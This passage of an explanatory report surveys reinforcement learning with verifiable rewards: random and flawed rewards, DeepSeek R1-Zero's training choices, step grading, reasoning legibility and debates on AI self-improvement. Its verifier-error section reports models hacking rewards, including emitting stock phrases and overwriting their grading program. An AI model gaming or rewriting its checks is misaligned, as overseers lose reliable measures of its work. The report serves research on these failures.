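*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of the starting model's role. The researchers took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic word problems, and the researchers assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained each version on both sets of answers, keeping the rewards the same, and ran each combination of version and answer set 16 times.

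| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run ended at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Within each set, both versions received the same number of wrong answers that were rewarded by chance, so the damage that Chen, Li and colleagues describe can't explain the difference. Contamination can't easily explain it either, because the researchers generated the problems themselves.

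These gains are erratic, which the averages don't show. In the second row, one run accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained in total. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The last row is more convincing, since a single run can't account for most of its gain.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs on a later version rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction alone apparently made the model write in a mathematical style, and random updates sometimes strengthened that style in a useful way.

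Random rewards improve accuracy only sometimes. Across twelve saved versions from the later phase of training, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Even in the version with the largest average gain, only four of eight runs reached high accuracy. A developer hoping to do without a verifier would still need correct answers to tell which runs had worked.

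### Training on a single problem

Another 2025 experiment, one-shot reinforcement learning, kept the reward correct but trained the model on a single problem over and over. When Shao and colleagues repeated it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 26.0 points, almost as much as with the full training set. With few exceptions, other model families gained nothing.

The experiment used a correct reward, so it can't show whether the reward has to be correct. But one problem can't teach the algebra, geometry and number theory that MATH-500 covers, so most of the gain must come from changes in how the model uses what it already knows. Training on one problem can also make a model worse, as when the geometry problem led Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to skip its working.

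The failures in other model families are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues used the same problem for every model, although the method's inventors had suggested that different models may need different problems. They also left out a term that the inventors had included in the training objective. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8%, compared with 71.2% for the one the inventors released.

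### When the wrong answer pays

Unlike a random reward, a flawed reward can consistently favour bad answers. When DeepSeek trained a model on a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but the Codeforces result shows only that the model got worse at a skill the reward didn't measure. To show that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model, DeepSeek would need evidence that people judged its answers to be less helpful.

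In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors mostly slow learning. If a verifier reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so the advantage of right answers shrinks from 1 to 0.2. At 50%, the advantage disappears, as with the coin toss. Above 50%, training favours wrong answers, which fits the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw with reversed rewards.

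In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.9%. Contamination may inflate the Qwen result, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed.

Errors that the model can trigger are much more dangerous, as these cases from the review show:

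| Flaw in the verifier | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% of answers correct, against 85.6% with an accurate verifier |
| Accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
| A language model as judge approves stock opening phrases | 94% of answers became just "Thought Process:" |
| The model can overwrite the program that grades it | 99.9% of answers cheated and 1.2% were correct |

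The toy model of checking also explains these results. A trigger that always gets a reward of 1 becomes more common just as a useful check would, provided the model produces it often enough for training to find it. Once the trigger guarantees the reward, a correct answer adds nothing to it, so training does nothing to maintain accuracy. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because its average reward was too low.

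When rule-based verifiers for mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, often because of formatting. This is safer than accepting wrong answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The pattern supports DeepSeek's decision to keep learned rewards away from reasoning tasks, but fixed rules are safe only if they check the right thing. In logic puzzles where the program checked only the predicted labels, models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. Weak code tests did less harm in another study, because they raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems.

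Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, and trained models rarely had more than 32 billion weights.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

Comparing true and random rewards on the same model gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement depends on the reward being correct. The random-reward run shows the effects of training without information about correctness, such as getting the model used to the prompt or amplifying its common habits. Any further improvement with true rewards comes from that information.

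| Model and test | Gain with true rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | +29.1 points | +21.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 | +15.3 points | +10.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B at the end of main pretraining, on new arithmetic problems | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |

On MATH-500, the reward accounts for about a quarter of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain and about 95% of OLMo-2-7B's. The difference probably reflects how much usable mathematics each model had learned before reinforcement learning, and how much of it a change in behavior could bring out.

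With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python first rose, as it did with random rewards, but then fell as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real from the correct rewards.

DeepSeek reports no random-reward run for R1-Zero, so nobody can divide its gain in the same way. Some of its improvement on AIME 2024 may not have required information about correctness, especially the part that conventional training also achieved. The rest is harder to explain without an accurate reward, because R1-Zero kept its lead on new problems, where Qwen's gains from random rewards mostly disappeared.

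## What did people still design, and what happened when they designed the reasoning itself?

Besides an accurate reward, DeepSeek's researchers chose R1-Zero's data, questions, prompt and several technical limits, and some of those choices affected what the model wrote before its answer. They tried grading individual steps and guiding the model with a search procedure, and gave up on both. They did design the reasoning for R1, the finished model they released to the public. People rewrote solutions in a more readable style, and the model learned to imitate them.

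### What R1-Zero's makers chose

*DeepSeek-R1* describes eight choices that could have influenced how R1-Zero reasoned. The last column is an interpretation, because the researchers rarely tested a choice on its own.

| Choice | What DeepSeek did | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Used a base model pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, mostly in Chinese and English | Shaped the content |
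| Prompt | Asked for reasoning first and an answer second | Shaped the content slightly |
| Layout reward | Paid as much for the right markers as for a correct answer | Made room |
| Training questions | Kept questions whose answers a program can check, and left out proofs | Shaped the content |
| Code tests | Ran each program on hidden tests of correctness and speed | Shaped the content |
| Clipping range | Let a token's probability change a great deal between batches | Made room |
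| Reference model | Replaced it every 400 steps | Made room |
| Length limit | Allowed 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536 | Made room |

The pretraining data probably mattered most, because it led the base model to check its reasoning occasionally, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that behavior. The prompt asked for reasoning but did not specify what kind.

The influence of the questions is easier to overlook. DeepSeek's researchers never told the model to check its work, but they gave it problems on which checking helps. Some of the logic puzzles were of the "24 game" type, in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. Like Countdown, this game suits a model that tries one combination after another and checks each result. A proof requires a different kind of care, because every step matters and there is no final number to match.

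The R1 researchers also had to build tests for code. They collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests are not public, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded any test that a known correct solution failed and, of the rest, kept those that caught known incorrect solutions. Some inputs were large enough to make slow programs run out of time, so the reward favoured solutions that were efficient as well as correct.

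*DeepSeek-R1* gives the clipping range only for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, where it was 10, compared with 0.2 in Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards. At 10, a successful answer can keep raising a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.22, eleven times the starting value, so a rare word can spread quickly. The lower limit would be a ratio of −9, but ratios can't be negative, so clipping never limits a downward push. The clipping rule and the reference model both treat every token alike, whether it belongs to a check or a digression.

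The length limit has some influence on the reasoning, because raising it gave very long answers a chance to earn the reward. Still, none of the eight choices gives the model a procedure to follow. DeepSeek's statement that it did not teach the model how to reason is fair if "teach" means giving instructions or examples.

### Rewarding the steps

Other researchers had already tried rewarding the reasoning itself. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared two approaches on GSM8K, one based on the reasoning process and one based only on final answers. They counted imitation of human-written solutions as process-based because the examples show every step. For reinforcement learning, they used a simple method that repeatedly selected good samples and fine-tuned the model on them. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The first two models in the table took the most common answer,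 and the other two used a reward model to help choose.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models solved nearly the same number of problems, but the one trained on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty steps. Surprisingly, the last two rows are almost equal. The reward model trained only on final-answer labels matched human judgments of the steps better than it matched those labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. The figures for faulty steps are also rough, since they come from only 200 solutions per model.

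In 2023, Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems and used far more labels. Their step-grading model chose among many sampled solutions to each MATH-500 problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of them. On 234 questions from recent school exams and contests, with 100 samples for each, the step grader picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

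This is good evidence that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions. But Lightman and colleagues chose not to use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions. Training is a harder test of the judge, because the model shifts towards writing whatever the judge overrates.

The labelling rules also fit badly with the kind of reasoning that R1-Zero developed. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step and multiplied the step scores. Suppose a model makes a mistake that the judge scores at 0.1, then notices and fixes it. The product can't rise above 0.1, however good the other steps are. A model trained against such a score would probably learn to avoid showing mistakes, and so would also show fewer corrections.

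### Why DeepSeek dropped step grading and tree search

DeepSeek's researchers tried a step-grading reward model early in the project. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why it didn't work out:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from other models may be unreliable, and human labels cost too much at scale.
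- A learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up makes the whole process more complicated and expensive.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) helps explain the last point. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a grader is trained on only a tiny fraction of them. As reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, the grader has to judge text that looks less and less like its training examples.

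The other failed attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. It was central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing programs. DeepSeek's researchers prompted the model to break its answers into marked steps, and a second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. They planned to train both networks on the answers the search found, then search again with the improved networks.

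The main problem was the size of the search space. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible continuations after only three tokens. The researchers capped the number of branches at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on second-best solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step.

DeepSeek still considers both methods useful for choosing among answers after training, and cautions that its failures do not mean others will fail. It reports no scores for either attempt. The case against step rewards therefore rests on one company's experience with one set-up, although later experiments support the worry about reward hacking.

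### Newer mixtures of the two signals

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often GRPO has nothing to learn from because every sampled answer is wrong. For an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, this happened on 41.7% of the MATH problems and 79.2% of a harder set. After a full pass of training, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%. The penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies to these questions, so the model may get worse at them.

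Their solution uses a learned step grader only when the group of answers to a question doesn't include both right and wrong ones. Otherwise, training follows the verifier as usual. When the grader is used, each step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same answer. Suppose one wrong answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first answer and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The average of all six is 0.73, so training encourages the first two steps of the first answer and only the first step of the second.

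The method compares steps with one another, so a stock phrase that raises every score equally gives no advantage. Average accuracy over six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-weight model and 12% for the 7-billion-weight one. When Agrawal and colleagues instead trained directly on the grader's overall score, that score rose while the verifier's score stayed flat, much as DeepSeek had warned.

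The sum may still favour long answers. Four mediocre steps scored 0.5 each give the first step a credit of 2.0, while two good steps scored 0.9 each give it only 1.8.

A simpler mixture adds the two signals with fixed weights. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares three such mixtures in small models, using the share of correct steps as the process score. The weights determine whether the garbled face-mask solution, with one correct step out of two and the right answer, scores higher than a solution with nine correct steps out of ten and a wrong answer.

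| Weight on process | Garbled steps, right answer | Nearly sound steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.81 |

With 90% of the weight on process, the wrong answer scores higher. That may be sensible if the aim is sound reasoning, but it means a right answer is no longer guaranteed to score higher than a wrong one.

Basing a small part of the reward on the reasoning steps can help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trains models on logic tasks with a reward that depends partly on matching a reference chain of steps. When the steps had no weight, performance on abductive problems, where the model must work back from observations to an explanation, fell below that of the pretrained model. Giving the steps a weight of 20% restored it. The method needs a reference chain for every problem, and most real questions don't have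 one.

Mathematics results are less clear. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct. GRPO training raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 64.5% to 71.7% with a correctness reward, 72.2% with the structure reward and 71.6% with both. The differences among these three results are too small to interpret without repeated runs. As with the random rewards on Qwen models, a reward that contains no information about correctness seems to have produced most of the gain.

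Some newer work tries to fix the graders. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a grader on a few step labels and many final-answer labels. It allows a step to "break" a solution and a later one to "repair" it, which suits reasoning that backtracks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids learned graders. The model builds its solution from program parts with declared input and output types, and software checks each part against those types. This needs no step labels and is harder to fool, but a part can pass the check and still produce the wrong number.

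### Putting human style back

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed languages and followed instructions poorly, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

1. The researchers sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on them.
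2. They ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. They fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems solved by the model from stage 2. The rest covered writing, translation, software projects and other general tasks.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

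The table shows selected scores after each stage. The Codeforces figure is a contest rating, and the others are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (the Chinese olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
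| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The stage 1 model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but the switch to a human style may not explain the whole gap, because the stage 1 model was not built from R1-Zero. According to the training settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers fine-tuned the original base model, which had scored 15.6%. A few thousand rewritten examples therefore reproduced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain without any reinforcement learning on that model. DeepSeek attributes the remaining shortfall to the small number of examples.

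The final scores are a better test, and they are mixed. R1 slightly beat R1-Zero on AIME but scored more than nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad and four lower on GPQA Diamond. By imitating a human style, R1 may have lost something useful that R1-Zero had found, and DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors". But a single olympiad has few problems, and the two models differ in their training data and rewards.

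Programming scores on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces improved at every stage. The largest gain on Aider-Polyglot came in stage 3, and DeepSeek credits the general and software-engineering examples added there. So designed examples produced much of the improvement in practical coding that right-or-wrong rewards on contest problems had not.

The rewriting also limits what we can learn from R1 about spontaneous reasoning, because people chose the style of lines such as "Hmm, okay, let me break this down". The researchers preferred examples that first made sense of the problem and then included reflection and verification. They also wanted a first-person voice, because users find it more engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1's vivid style may win unwarranted trust and that such patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered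 heuristics".

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese because its base model's pretraining data was mostly in those two languages. An answer-matching verifier does not check the language of the reasoning, so its reward did not discourage the mixing. For R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. On an English question, a 1,000-word chain with 50 Chinese words would score 0.95.

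GRPO can make this small penalty strong because it divides each reward's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and the last has 5% of its words in Chinese. The rewards differ only by 0.05, but the mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 right ones would get.

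The researchers tested this reward on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Without it, language consistency got steadily worse during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. They accepted the lower coding scores because people found the output easier to read. This is a process reward in a narrow sense, since it depends on how the model writes and not on whether its steps are sound. The experiment covers one small model, so the reward's effect on R1's scores is unknown.

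### Can people still read it?

Language mixing is one case of a broader worry, that reasoning trained only on outcomes will stop resembling ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical argument for it. They measure drift as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's, which grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. The expected reward depends only on the total probability of the right answer, summed over every chain of thought that could lead to it. The chains can therefore change in any way, as long as they still lead to that answer. Sullivan and Koller prove that training only on outcomes sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does, because it keeps fitting the model to a fixed set of examples.

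That proof shows what training permits, which may be far from what training does in practice. Their other main theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the reward, is less alarming than it sounds, because becoming reliably right counts as drift under this definition. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14 on the answer alone. A model that is wrong one time in a million has a drift of 1.06, even if its English is perfect.

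Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answer alone can produce the drift. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that reasons as people do and still answers correctly must be using words differently. But a model could also write, in plain language, a correct argument that few people would have thought of.

The experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the base model couldn't already do the task. Separate runs from the same model on the same data developed different habits, so one model might not be able to follow the reasoning of another trained on the same tasks. In one example, a small Llama model trained on GSM8K confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

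Evidence from large models needs care, as R1 shows. A 2025 paper by Jose reported that R1's reasoning was often illegible, with an average score of 4.3 from a GPT-4o judge, where higher is worse. The blogger nostalgebraist re-ran the experiment in *r1 cot illegibility revisited* with the same 100 science questions and code but a different company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.28, and the share of answers scoring 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero. R1 also answered more questions correctly on the new host, 40.5% against 36.6%, which suggests that the first host was running it badly. Jose accepted the criticism and said that the paper doesn't properly support some of its claims.

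*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested the readability of about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models by giving the opening part of each to a much weaker model and recording whether it could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to help the weaker model slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were large exceptions, tying for third in accuracy and ranking first and third for helpfulness.

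R1's chains were among the longest, so they were useful to a weaker model but slow to read. Its good rank is weak evidence about R1-Zero, because R1 had learned from examples that people had rewritten to be readable. The best available description of R1-Zero's chains is DeepSeek's complaint of "poor readability".

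## What does this show about progress without understanding a model's weights?

DeepSeek's researchers did not need to know what any of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights did. This bears on an old dispute about how quickly AI could improve itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that beats people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog essay, follows the idea from Good to today's AI companies. R1-Zero is a difficult case for sceptics who expect the loop to be slow because nobody, human or machine, understands intelligent systems well enough to keep improving them.

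### Who thinks understanding is the bottleneck

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human abilities by 2045, a turning point he called the singularity. *Existential risk from AI*, a set of reading notes, reproduces the main passages. Allen and Greaves observed that as scientists go deeper into natural systems, "we typically find that we require more and more specialized knowledge", and their theories grow more complicated. They called this the complexity brake. They applied it to the human mind and concluded that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

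That conclusion needs two claims: that the mind gets harder to understand as research goes on, and that builders of intelligent software have to understand it. R1-Zero bears only on the second. According to AI Impacts' outline of the article, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), Allen allowed for three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to copy brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Language models are an attempt to build from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had already replied that the singularity "does not require understanding", because scanning technology lets people simulate systems they can't explain.

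Lambert, whose team named RLVR, applies the complexity brake to engineering instead of brain science. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models have become central to building better models. But he expects friction to reduce the gains from every round of improvement, so that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. The friction comes from the difficulty of making many improvements work together in one system, and it would exist even if neuroscientists understood the brain perfectly.

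The idea that an AI must understand itself comes partly from people who expected rapid self-improvement. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It would read its own code, find the flaws and rewrite it. But a language model's skill is in its weights, and its code is a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. So anyone who pictures self-improvement as Yudkowsky did has a reason to doubt that language models can do it.

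New Savanna's *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) raises this doubt. The blogger asks what it would mean for a language model to examine its own code, and posts a reply from Anthropic's chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude writes, "The weights are not readable the way code is readable". It adds that a model looking at its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers and no concepts or intentions, and that a system can't fully analyse itself, for reasons related to Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.

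### The argument from R1-Zero

The case against these sceptics goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards made a language model much better at mathematics and contest programming.
2. Nobody specified the new behaviours, such as checking and backtracking.
3. Nobody read the model's weights to get the gain.
4. So large gains are possible without an understanding of the weights.
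5. An AI system could run the same kind of training.
6. So an AI system could get large gains in other AI systems, including its own successors, without understanding their weights.

The gain was large on problems like those in the training. R1-Zero scored about twice as high on AIME 2024 as the conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3. It also became worse at following precise instructions, and researchers still disagree about how much of its gain was new ability and how much was greater reliability. But greater reliability alone would be very valuable for an AI that does research. A model that finds the right fix for a bug on its first attempt is far more useful than one that finds it once in fifty attempts and can't tell which one was right.

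The claim that nobody specified the behaviours needs the most qualification. The base model already checked its work occasionally, and people chose questions on which checking helps. But the argument about weights doesn't depend on this claim, because nobody would have read the weights even if DeepSeek had written out a procedure for checking and trained the model to follow it. The claim matters more for Allen and Greaves, who thought the builders of intelligent software would need a theory of how thinking works. DeepSeek's researchers had no such theory. The behaviours probably came from human writing in the pretraining data, and nobody had to analyse that writing to extract them.

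The claim that nobody read the weights is well supported. Each training update applies the same calculation to every weight, and this works whether or not anyone knows what a given weight does. DeepSeek doesn't describe its researchers ever looking inside the model to decide what to do next. The studies that looked inside models trained this way came later.

However, pretraining works the same way, and nearly all neural-network training has for decades, so large gains without an understanding of the weights were not new in 2025. R1-Zero is more interesting because it learned from its own answers instead of text that people wrote. AlphaZero had already learned chess and Go from its own games, but mathematics and programming are much closer to the work of building AI.

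The appeal to Gödel is a better objection to a machine that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed more than 20 years ago than to reinforcement learning. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in Der Spiegel, describes how the machine would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent. Such proofs are very hard to construct, and a limit on what a system can prove is a real problem for that machine. Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on proofs, and an AI that trained a separate copy of itself wouldn't need to analyse itself from the inside.

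The chatbot's reply on New Savanna accepts that methods such as genetic algorithms improve systems by "blind variation plus selection", and adds that people have to set the criterion. RLVR is much closer to this than to self-analysis. A sceptic who accepts such methods can then object only that people supply the standard of success, which concerns how answers are checked rather than whether anyone understands the weights.

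### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that researchers like to build in knowledge because it helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge can later hinder progress.

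Sutton agrees with Allen and Greaves that minds are complicated, and calls their contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex". But he concludes that, because minds can't be described simply, researchers should stop trying to build descriptions of them into programs and instead build methods that can find the complexity. The complexity brake slows people who need to understand a mind before they can build one, and Sutton thinks researchers don't need to.

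In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) gives a similar explanation for the success of RLVR, which was a new stage in the laboratories' training. Karpathy thinks the older stages could hardly have produced the same problem-solving strategies, because nobody knows what the best reasoning looks like for a language model. The model therefore has to find out what works for it.

R1-Zero fits Sutton's account fairly well, since DeepSeek's researchers got further with a plain outcome reward than with graded steps. But Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from more computation, and DeepSeek's attempt at tree search failed. R1-Zero also needed the human knowledge that its base model had learned from an enormous amount of text, although nobody had turned that knowledge into rules.

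### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding" covers several things in this dispute, and R1-Zero needed some of them. It did not need an understanding of the weights.

Understanding a model's weights might still help. Outcome rewards give every token of a correct answer the same credit. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* proposes adjusting how much each token counts in the update, based on how reasoning features inside the model change in the sentences that follow. When every answer to a question gets the same score, the reward comes from these features instead. This is an early attempt to use knowledge of a model's internals as a training signal. If it worked well, a developer who understood the weights could get the same gain with less computation, and an AI system might one day do the same.

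DeepSeek did need some understanding of training dynamics, meaning how a model's behaviour changes during training. Its researchers had to learn which clipping ranges and model sizes worked, mostly by trial and error, and much of the theory was missing or wrong. For example, several teams used code that divided by answer length, apparently by accident, and their models improved anyway.

Better knowledge of the training dynamics does help improve models, and people can get it without looking inside the model. In the sample-difficulty study, the researchers sorted the training problems by how often a model solved them in eight tries. Training on the easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set, which also included the hardest problems. Harmful problems often did no visible damage at first, and accuracy collapsed only after many updates. Developers can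 discover these effects by counting correct answers.

The researchers had to know how to check answers. OLMo-2-7B, for example, gained little on new arithmetic problems when its rewards were random. DeepSeek's answer matcher contains no mathematical knowledge. That knowledge was in the reference answers, which somebody had to work out, and in the known correct solutions that the researchers used to discard bad code tests.

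The model improved before anyone had a good theory of why the method worked. An explanation is more useful for the next project. For example, a developer who knows why training fails on problems the model never solves can choose easier ones from the start, instead of after a failed run.

R1-Zero's success is strong evidence against the claim that an AI would have to read its own weights to improve AI. It is weaker evidence against Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. They were wrong if they meant that people need a theory of thinking before they can build software that solves hard problems. But DeepSeek's researchers needed knowledge about experiments and checking, and that knowledge could become harder to get as models grow more complex.

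### Could an AI repeat it on itself?

The argument is weakest when extended from people to AI systems. Being able to run a training script doesn't mean an AI knows which script to run, what to reward, or whether a result is real.

R1-Zero's gain drew on pretraining, and this is the most common objection to counting it as progress without understanding a model's weights. But pretraining doesn't require anyone to read the weights either. The reliance on pretraining does limit how often the method can work, because reinforcement learning can bring out a base model's learned abilities only once. To go further, an AI system would probably need a better base model, which takes more data and far more money than the reinforcement learning did.

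Answers are harder to verify in AI research than in school mathematics. If RLVR were applied to AI research, each answer would be a training recipe, and the verifier would train a model with it and test the result. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million graded answers. Grading that many recipes with runs as large as R1-Zero's, at $202,000 each, would cost about $1.07 trillion. A test run on a tiny model might cost $10, which would reduce the total to $53 million, an amount a large company could afford. But results from small models can mislead. DeepSeek's method failed on its smallest models, so an automated researcher testing only on small models might have rejected the recipe that produced R1-Zero.

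Karpathy's autoresearch project lets AI agents run experiments on GPUs to improve a single measurement, such as how well a model predicts held-out text. Lambert expects agents to do well at this, but he notes that people don't always find a model with a better score more useful, and that a leading model has to improve on many measurements at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of later-stage training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. R1-Zero's training damaged several other abilities, and its reward did not reflect the damage.

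Schlak quotes the computer scientist Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, making a similar point about checking: "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". Yang argues that if an AI system can't tell whether its change is an improvement, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round. Yang adds that people still decide which part of the code the AI works on.

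Computing power limits the loop even when the checks are good. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and an AI is twice as capable as the team that built it. With the same time and resources, the AI could build a system √2, or about 1.41, times as capable as the team, which is only about 70% as capable as the AI itself. The loop would then produce weaker systems instead of stronger ones. Nobody knows the true exponent, or whether one number can describe intelligence. But OpenAI reported that each extra point of o1's accuracy took more computation than the last, which is consistent with rising difficulty. R1-Zero's low cost doesn't contradict this, because DeepSeek had already paid for the base model.

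This may also have been a one-time gain. Karpathy credits most of 2025's progress to laboratories working through the "overhang" of the new stage, meaning gains that were already available but that nobody had yet realized. Lambert describes the years since 2023 as a series of such gains: larger models in 2023, long reasoning by 2025, and better tools for every part of development in 2026. The usual reply is that one-time gains can add up to rapid progress as long as someone keeps finding the next one. Lambert doubts that AI systems will find it. He expects them to be very good at improving existing methods but worries that this won't produce new methods.

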